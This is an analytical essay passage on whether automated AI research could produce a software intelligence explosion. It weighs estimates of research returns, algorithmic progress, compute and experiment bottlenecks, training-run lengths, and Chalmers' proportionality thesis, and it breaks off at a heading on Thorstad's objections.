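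Research productivity fell in nearly every other field the paper examined. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. In the mid-1980s, each clinical trial for breast cancer was associated with about 16 extra years of life per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was less than one. Cancer research was one of a few exceptions, in that its productivity rose for about a decade before falling, which suggests that ideas can get easier to find for a while.

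Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study by Bloom and colleagues, objects to the word "harder". It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. Another doubling now adds about 32 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first did, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

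### Why chips have a low β

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, a roughly 16-fold increase. The number of transistors therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which puts *r* at about 5. If adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive, so that λ is 1, then β is only about 0.2.

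Computer chips, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, have an *r* far above the threshold for acceleration. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers, who used up the available ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues found that chips had weaker diminishing returns than every other case where they could estimate β, except one measure of cotton research in which productivity rose.

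| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β, if λ is 1 | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of American listed companies, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Productivity of the American economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

These figures come from the 2017 working paper. The 2019 online appendix uses two other ways of adjusting research spending for pay, which lower β to 2.5 or 2.6 for the whole economy and leave it at 0.2 for chips.

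The threshold of 1 matters only where the product can do the research. Better corn doesn't speed up corn research, so there was no feedback loop for corn's low *r* to stop. If the chip researchers had been programs running on their own chips, the workforce could have grown far more than 18-fold, because chips became about three million times as dense. The programs would still have had to wait for each new factory. The figure of 5 may also overstate the returns to chip research, since some of the progress came from discoveries in other fields.

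Full automation would lead to rapid acceleration if *r* for AI software were close to its value for chips, but the extra progress would soon fade if *r* were close to its value for the whole economy. Because the outcome depends on this value, *r* has to be measured for AI itself.

### Working out *r* for AI

When a technology improves at a steady rate, *r* is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For AI, the technology's growth rate is that of algorithmic efficiency. Both growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln(3), or about 1.1.

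Cunningham and colleagues use round numbers for the leading companies. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and so do both the number of staff and the computing power for experiments. This gives

*r* = ln(3) / ln(3) = 1,

which is exactly on the threshold. Small changes in the inputs push the answer to one side or the other.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort doubles every year | *r* if effort triples every year |
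|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The calculation assumes progress is steady. If progress is speeding up while effort grows at a constant rate, the true *r* is higher than this ratio, because effort is already growing faster than ideas get harder to find. The two growth rates must also cover the same years. AI agents now do part of the research, so effort has probably grown faster lately than staff numbers have, and dividing a recent rate of progress by an older rate of hiring would overestimate *r*.

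The ratio also doesn't determine λ and β separately. For example, *r* is 1 whether both are 0.4 or both are 1. If developers put their gains into speed instead of copies, only β matters, so progress would accelerate if β is 0.4 and hold steady if it is 1.

### From three times a year to sixty

Researchers usually infer gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing models from different years and estimating how much less training compute the newer ones needed for the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well models predict text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, meaning that efficiency grew nearly threefold each year.

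Several other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year, and a study of falling prices that found about threefold. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, a modest standard from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

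Recent estimates tend to be higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, raised his best guess to a tenfold gain per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, at the top of the range, looks at how quickly the least compute needed to reach each level of ability falls.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
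|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 | Pre-training only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 to 3.5 times | 2 to 40 | Mostly pre-training |
| The paper behind the ECI (2025) | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training |
| MIRI | 60 times | – | Catching up with earlier models |

(Cunningham and colleagues give the second estimate as 3.5 and apply it to all stages of training, while Epoch AI lists it as 3.)

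The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study leaves out gains made after pre-training, including those from the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Ho's newer guess includes those gains, but he has little to base it on because companies publish few figures for the compute they use after pre-training.

It also matters whether a model is the first to reach some level of ability or only catches up. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability and used 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. But the developer needed the teacher first, and a calculation that counts only the small model's compute leaves out the teacher's. A feedback loop depends on how fast developers get past the best existing model, so MIRI's figure is probably much too high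 for estimating *r*.

Small samples also make estimates of efficiency growth unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²). Epoch AI treats such results as outliers, but many published trends are based on only a handful of models. Statistical methods that use more of the data have problems too. One assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which Whitfill argues could make one of Ho's estimated growth rates as much as nine times too high.

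Ho still thinks that severalfold progress per year is likely, because different methods lead to that conclusion. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad exam of school and university subjects, which implies a twofold to fivefold gain per year. The Claude models that set records in 2026 on fewer than 10²⁶ operations are also evidence of fast progress, though not of an exact rate.

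### Estimates on both sides of 1

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates *r* for several fields of software. One case is the chess program Stockfish, which volunteer developers have improved continuously. Its record from 2013 to 2024 shows how much less computing each new version needed to play as well as an old one, with a sudden improvement in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. The paper estimates *r* for Stockfish at about 0.8, slightly too low for a loop to accelerate. It also applies the same approach to fields such as computer vision and reinforcement learning. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises the paper's results for software as an *r* of about 1.25 and uses this as its default.

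In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly different kinds of AI had become more efficient. The training compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months, while for translation it halved every four to six months. For language models, they averaged an estimate of slower improvement in training efficiency with one of faster improvement in running costs, and settled on a halving time of six months, or a fourfold improvement a year. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, so *r* is probably above 1.

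Eth and Davidson also caution that *r* might be very different if AI researchers moved from today's language models to an entirely different approach. In a survey of algorithms of all kinds, nearly half of the types had barely improved for decades on problems with large amounts of data, while about a quarter had taken less than a year on average to double in efficiency.

Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in two ways. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central values were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But the uncertainty was so large that the estimates as a whole fell on both sides of 1.

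For their second estimate, they used figures for OpenAI from the end of 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight and people one third, roughly in line with their shares of the cost. Combined effort then grew about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency improving threefold,

*r* = ln(3) / ln(3.2) ≈ 0.95.

That describes a company in which staff and computing power grow together. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips would be fixed and only the thinking could grow. If thinking contributes a third of research effort, and extra thinking can only partly make up for missing experiments, then *r* falls to about 0.3, a third of its former value. The same correction puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, including those based on papers.

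This correction matters more than the dispute over algorithmic progress. With Ho's newer figure of tenfold a year, the OpenAI calculation gives an *r* of 2.0 before the correction and 0.7 after it. For *r* to reach 1 with fixed computing power, efficiency would have to improve about thirtyfold a year, or about ninefold if thinking contributed half of research effort. The objection that ideas get harder to find is therefore much stronger when combined with a shortage of computing power than on its own.

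### Counting researchers and papers

None of these numbers is reliable enough to settle the question. A count of papers is a poor measure of research effort because many of the people who train models at AI companies publish little. Deciding which papers to count is also hard. Residual connections, a design that lets information skip past layers of a network, came from computer vision and are now standard in language models. Counting only language papers would miss that work, but adding all vision papers would include much that never helped language models.

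Counting only one company's staff and chips creates a different error. Intel's research effort rose so much that its research productivity seems to have fallen by a factor of 347 since 1971, compared with 18 for the whole industry. The gap is mainly due to Intel doing only 0.4 per cent of the industry's chip research in 1971. OpenAI has also grown from a small base while using ideas from universities and competitors. If effort in the wider field grew more slowly than at OpenAI, the true *r* would be higher than an estimate based on the company's figures.

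Bloom and colleagues had to abandon some cases because they couldn't measure the total research effort. The falling price of light, for example, has a long historical record, but it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which they couldn't combine into a single measure. Erdil and colleagues report the more basic problem that, in many fields, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The data often can't rule out this assumption, though few people believe it, so the estimates of *r* depend heavily on what the researchers assumed beforehand.

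The measure of progress has a similar flaw, because "algorithmic efficiency" includes better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have broadly similar designs. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and Ho doubts that its new design features can explain a gain that large. Better data probably explains a large part of it, which fits Patel and Han's experiments on small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some of the gain also comes from designs that work best in large training runs. If so, growth in computing power caused part of the gain.

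AI developers have spent heavily on data. Surge AI, one of their suppliers, had more than a billion dollars in revenue by August 2025. If gains attributed to researchers actually came from thousands of paid specialists writing examples, the estimates understate the effort and overstate *r*. A feedback loop would still be possible, because AI systems can also write examples and build practice tasks, but it would depend on whether they can do this as well as the specialists.

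### Three years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use such estimates to make a forecast for their imagined company, where 30 fast AI systems replace each researcher and the number of chips stays fixed. They ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| AI progress, at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
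|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

"Progress" here means the combined effect of better software and more computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has recently contributed half, so it would take six years' worth of software progress alone to equal three years of total progress.

Three assumptions have the most influence on the result:

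- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast when AI takes over, with a median of 8.
- **The value of *r*.** It starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden lowered the historical estimates because computing power stays fixed, then raised them because AI researchers would become more intelligent as well as more numerous.
- **The distance to the limit.** Software can become between a million (10⁶) and ten million billion (10¹⁶) times as efficient before it can improve no further.

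The 60 per cent forecast depends mostly on the first assumption. To fit three years of total progress into one, software has to advance six times as fast as it has recently. Davidson and Houlden assume the initial speed-up is distributed evenly between 2 and 32 on a logarithmic scale, which gives it about a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 6. The forecast would be almost the same if progress stayed at its initial pace for the whole year.

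The evidence for that speed-up is thin, because it consists of researchers' guesses about conditions nobody has worked in. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much faster overall progress would become, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. When they estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the combined estimates were almost three times as high. In another set of interviews, researchers said having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by only 40 per cent, which suggests that a large AI workforce could achieve a lot with few chips.

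Ten years of progress in one depends more on the other two assumptions, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limit. At a steady pace, software would have to advance 20 times as fast as it has recently for the whole year, and there is only a 17 per cent chance that the initial speed-up is that large. The limit also has to be at least ten tenfold gains away, and the chance of that is about 48 per cent. If these two are independent, a steady pace would produce ten years of progress in only about 8 per cent of cases. Roughly 20 per cent of cases reach ten years of progress, so in the rest of them progress must have accelerated after AI took over.

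Acceleration often ends early in this model, because *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is 12 tenfold gains away, progress would speed up for the first two and slow down for the other ten. This steady fall is an assumption, and if *r* stayed high until software was close to its limit, acceleration would last much longer.

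The simulations also leave out growth in computing power, which would probably continue and add to progress, but they assume that people never pause to check the work's safety or to understand the results. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers. They mainly conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

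Ho is more sceptical. He agrees that automation would speed up progress, and his higher estimate of algorithmic efficiency makes an explosion look more likely in the standard model. But he thinks the model counts gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers, and after reviewing the evidence he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at about 15 per cent.

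## Would experiments, chips and data hold fast thinkers back?

An AI researcher that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for its experiments. A two-week test of a new training method would feel to it like 38 years. Some critics of the intelligence explosion conclude that fast thinkers would spend most of their time waiting, and that progress would then depend on the supply of chips.

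Tom Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers can't tell from first principles which methods will work, so they have to run experiments, which need computing power. Clever researchers can use that power better, but only up to a point. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments. With a fixed number of chips, progress would eventually slow however many AI researchers there were.

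AI companies spend as if experiments matter. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research computing in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) report new evidence of the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest of the computing goes to trial runs of various sizes, synthetic data, and models that the companies never release.

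This spending doesn't prove that experiments would hold back faster thinkers, because companies can buy more chips but can't hire people who think ten times faster. AI systems that do research would provide that speed, but they would compete with experiments for the same chips. That competition has already begun, as OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues).

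### Can thinking replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies then use 2 per cent more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2, and if they use only half a per cent more, it is 0.5. Economists call inputs substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Bakers and ovens are strong complements, because a bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker.

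Most models of AI research use one of two formulas. The simpler one, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, fixes the elasticity at 1:

research output = compute^*a* × thinking^(1 − *a*)

The other allows any constant elasticity of substitution σ, and economists call it CES for short:

research output = [*a* × compute^ρ + (1 − *a*) × thinking^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight (*a* = 0.5) and a company gets ten times as much thinking but no more chips. Under Cobb–Douglas, its output grows by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1), its output grows by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8, and even unlimited thinking could only double the original output.

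| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | none |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Any elasticity of substitution below 1 limits output, but if it is only just below 1, the limit is so high that it hardly matters at first. Researchers at Epoch AI supported the bottleneck objection with an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and machinery is about 0.7. That value would limit AI research to five or six times its present pace. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

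Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers faster or cleverer. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually redesign their work around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could do that redesign in days or weeks. But they would still have to find a way of doing AI research that needs fewer experiments, and estimates from manufacturing don't show whether one exists.

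### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, research computing per employee rose more than proportionally, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. If this estimate is right, thinking is a good substitute for computing power.

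They then measured the same computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning training runs close in size to the largest models. Models kept growing, so a useful test of a new method may have needed more computing power every year. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and companies paid for them anyway. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

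If a company's research computing and largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more experiments near the size of its largest run than before. Whether it has gained anything depends on which kind of experiment researchers learn more from, and spending figures don't measure that.

The condition for an explosion also depends on the elasticity. With substitutes, λ must be larger than β, as in the familiar condition. Under Cobb–Douglas, λ times thinking's share of research effort must be larger than β, which is harder to satisfy. With complements, β must be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and point out that if it were true, human researchers alone could cause an explosion.

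Both estimates rest on weak data. Figures for research computing were unavailable for most years, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is sensitive to how chip prices are calculated, and another method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Even at 0.89, with equal weights, the ceiling would be more than 300 times the present pace.

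In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies assign research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

A shortage of chips could also make ideas less valuable. Ho and colleagues' estimate of nearly threefold progress a year implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain. They trained small transformers with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more computing power each weakened version needed.

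Most of the improvements each made less than a twofold difference. Together with the transformer design itself, they made small models only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the gains must overlap.

But the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the scale of training in 2023 and estimated that the move to transformers alone gave a gain of 352 times. They could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that total came from two changes whose value depends on the scale of training: the move to transformers, and Hoffmann's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. These are long extrapolations, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights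 and Chinchilla had 70 billion.

If they are roughly right, measured progress can continue without any new discoveries. Suppose a company simply trained larger transformers every year. Its methods would seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Once training compute stopped growing, the apparent progress would stop too. The company might also struggle to find another method like the transformer, because a design that is excellent at large scale can look mediocre in a small experiment.

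Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for methods that suit those chips, as university laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, we can infer little from the record about what these researchers would find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson raise a related worry in Forethought's earlier report on the software loop. Each increase in computing power may have given researchers a new set of easy improvements, and if hardware stayed fixed, they would have only one set to use up. After allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

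### Getting more from each experiment

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, as Eth and Davidson imagine, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Doubling efficiency would double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. Research effort would double even if the two were perfect complements, and the loop would accelerate whenever λ was larger than β, as in the simple model.

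This works only if experiments of a fixed size stay informative. A sceptic can reply that researchers need tests near the frontier, and that the frontier moves up with every gain in efficiency. Davidson points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. That is good evidence against the extreme estimate of zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers also rose and may have made up for the missing experiments.

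Small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known method will scale is easier than predicting whether a new one will work. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a researcher gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-2. Anyone who tested it only on GPT-2 could have abandoned a very useful method.

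Companies with few chips can produce important ideas. Epoch AI cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which devised a widely known method of reinforcement learning and an efficient way to store what a model has read. A shortage of chips can push such companies towards risky ideas that save a lot of computing power. But companies with more chips can test more ideas and check whether they still work at scale.

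The interviews took place in March 2024 and supplied some of the guesses behind Davidson and Houlden's forecast. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered the same scenario, with 30 copies of each staff member working at 30 times human speed. They estimated how long it would then take to make the progress that would otherwise take a given number of years.

| Researcher | Normal time, and time in the scenario | Speed-up | Gain from using smaller experiments |
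|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | more than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 | 15 to 20% |

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They disagreed much more about how far better planning could help. One thought that competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as anyone could, while another thought that better use of staff and chips could speed up a project by 10 to 100 times. Researcher 4 expected the acceleration to fade over a longer period, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

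Even the cautious answers may be too high for a loop that runs on software alone, because in the scenario computing power kept growing at its usual rate and the AI workers had their own chips. The interviewers also found the five interviewees through their own contacts, and believed the group represented people who expect fairly fast progress.

Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply implausibly low ceilings on the speed of progress. He can't believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, when they could do so much to design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software. He is judging conditions nobody has seen, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

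He concludes that a shortage of chips probably wouldn't matter much in the early stages. The table above casts a little doubt on this, since a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by 32 at an elasticity of 1 but by only 10 at 0.83. In April 2025 he estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Ho's more sceptical estimate of 15 per cent for a similar event falls inside that range.

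### A company with a week to do a year's work

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask what would happen if today's researchers were slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
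| Ability | nobody above today's median | today's mixture | everyone world-class |

SlowCorp's staff would have a week to use a year's worth of computing power. They would barely have time to write the code for their experiments, let alone learn from one before planning the next. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its own time or less. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, so it should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about twenty times. He asks anyone who expects SlowCorp to do terribly but AutomatedCorp to gain little to explain why human thinking speed is special.

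The CES formula offers one explanation. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, a tenth of the thinking makes research 5.5 times slower, but ten times the thinking makes it only 1.8 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland make the same point with a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would badly damage the crop but a hundred times as much would help little. Under Cobb–Douglas, the slowdown and the speedup are both 3.2-fold. The thought experiment therefore can't settle how well thinking replaces experiments, because a reader who believes the two are strong complements can consistently reject the symmetry.

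Greenblatt and Lifland reply that today's balance is unlikely to be special, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012. An alien civilisation whose researchers thought 50 times more slowly could use the same argument to claim that thinking faster would help it little, and it would be wrong if we are right about SlowCorp.

The present might be special after all, because companies choose how many chips to buy and how many people to hire, and they try not to leave either idle. They may therefore stay near the point where extra thinking begins to help less, however large they grow. But this applies mainly to the number of staff. Companies have never been able to adjust thinking speed in this way, because they can't hire someone who thinks 50 times faster at any salary. Quality is also hard to buy. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess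 of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

### How short can a training run be?

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, each new model takes time to train. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expected companies to reach that limit around 2027.

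AI companies have some choice over how long they train a model. A company that expects slow progress can choose a long training run, but during an intelligence explosion the model might be out of date before it was finished. Eth and Davidson suppose that runs take two months and that training then becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Shortening the run therefore leaves less of the efficiency gain for improving the model's abilities.

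In the simple model in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, retraining delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than seven months.

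Eth and Davidson add that runs could approach zero length if each were somewhat shorter than the last. But runs can keep getting shorter without approaching zero. For example, runs of 40, 30, 25 and 22.5 days, with each reduction half the previous one, never fall below 20 days. Even approaching zero would not be enough for growth without bound, which by Ord's result on generation times requires the lengths to add up to a finite total.

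### Waiting for the world

More chips can speed up an experiment that runs on a computer, but they can't make a patient recover faster or a crop ripen sooner. One interviewed researcher cited robotics, where data from real machines is scarce, and controlling fusion reactors, where only a real reactor can confirm that a method works. This researcher thought the best use of abundant thinking might be to build laboratories that produce results much faster, and that these could look very different from laboratories designed for human staff.

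Running many copies of an AI system can reduce some of this waiting. Suppose a system is learning to run small businesses, and it takes a month to see whether a decision was good. Ten thousand copies could try ten thousand decisions in the same month. But if the system needs twenty rounds of decisions, each based on the results of the last, it will take twenty months however fast it thinks. Simulated businesses would be quicker, if somebody knew enough about real ones to make the simulation accurate.

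The same problem affects the data that AI systems need to learn ordinary jobs. Forethought considers the objection that today's methods would need millions of recordings of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The author looked hard for such data bottlenecks but remained sceptical that they would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. Much depends on whether AI researchers can first find methods that learn from fewer examples, as people do.

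Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the general objection in his 2008 essay "Thinkism", his word for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Using ageing as one example, he argued that no mind, however powerful, could work out how the human body functions just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Somebody would have to do many experiments, and living cells and people can't go through them at the speed of a computer.

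One answer is that a better mind would need less evidence. In "That Alien Message", also from 2008, Yudkowsky claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if that is true, the reasoner would not yet know that general relativity was correct, because three frames would also fit many other theories. Physicists needed observations of Mercury and of starlight near the sun to choose between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's.

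DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a more realistic case. It learned to predict the shapes of proteins, often in minutes, where laboratory work can take months or years. It got far more out of the existing data than biologists had, which counts against Kelly. But it had to learn from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about five decades. Better thinking can therefore bring a sudden advance in a field where the right data already exist, but progress in other fields may have to wait until researchers collect them.

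Kelly's argument is weaker against the software loop, because AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider possible would rely mainly on tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as programming and optimising algorithms. The loop would slow down, however, if further progress in AI research came to depend on abilities that AI systems can learn only from slow feedback, such as judging which research programme will still look worthwhile after two years.

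## Do gains in intelligence repeat, or do they run out?

Even with unlimited chips and instant experiments, the software loop could fade, because each smarter AI system might find it harder to design one smarter than itself. Good assumed this wouldn't happen. Philosophers have since made his assumption an explicit premise and argued over whether it is true.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out Good's argument as a chain of machines. The first machine more intelligent than any person exceeds its maker by some amount, δ (delta). The argument then runs as follows:

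1. If a machine exceeds its maker by at least δ, it can create a machine that exceeds anything its maker could create, again by at least δ.
2. Unless something prevents it, it will do so.
3. After enough steps the chain reaches superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The first step relies on the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in ...". Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and suggests that opponents should attack it. Few did at first, and in 2012 he expressed mild disappointment that none of the 27 authors who had commented on his paper had focused on it.

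The thesis doesn't always have to hold for the argument to work. It could hold for only one family of AI designs, and for a limited number of generations. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, it takes 49 generations to reach superintelligence. The table shows what happens if the gain shrinks along the way.

| Change in the gain from one generation to the next | First three gains | Highest level the chain can approach |
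|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 10%, 10% | no limit |
| 2% smaller | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% | about 130 times the start |
| 3% smaller | 10%, 9.7%, 9.4% | 26 times |
| 10% smaller | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.7 times |
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.2 times |

If each generation's gain is 2 per cent smaller than the last, the chain still reaches a hundredfold total gain after about 144 generations, but if each is 3 per cent smaller, it never comes close. Nobody can measure the returns on intelligence precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

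The figures also assume a scale on which "a hundred times as intelligent" means something. Chalmers offers a version of the argument that needs no such scale. It requires only an ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, and his example is programming. Programming ability would then explode, but other abilities would increase only to the extent that they rise with it or that good programmers can build systems that have them.

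He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks an explosion is more likely to fail because people or AI systems choose not to proceed.

### Thorstad's objections

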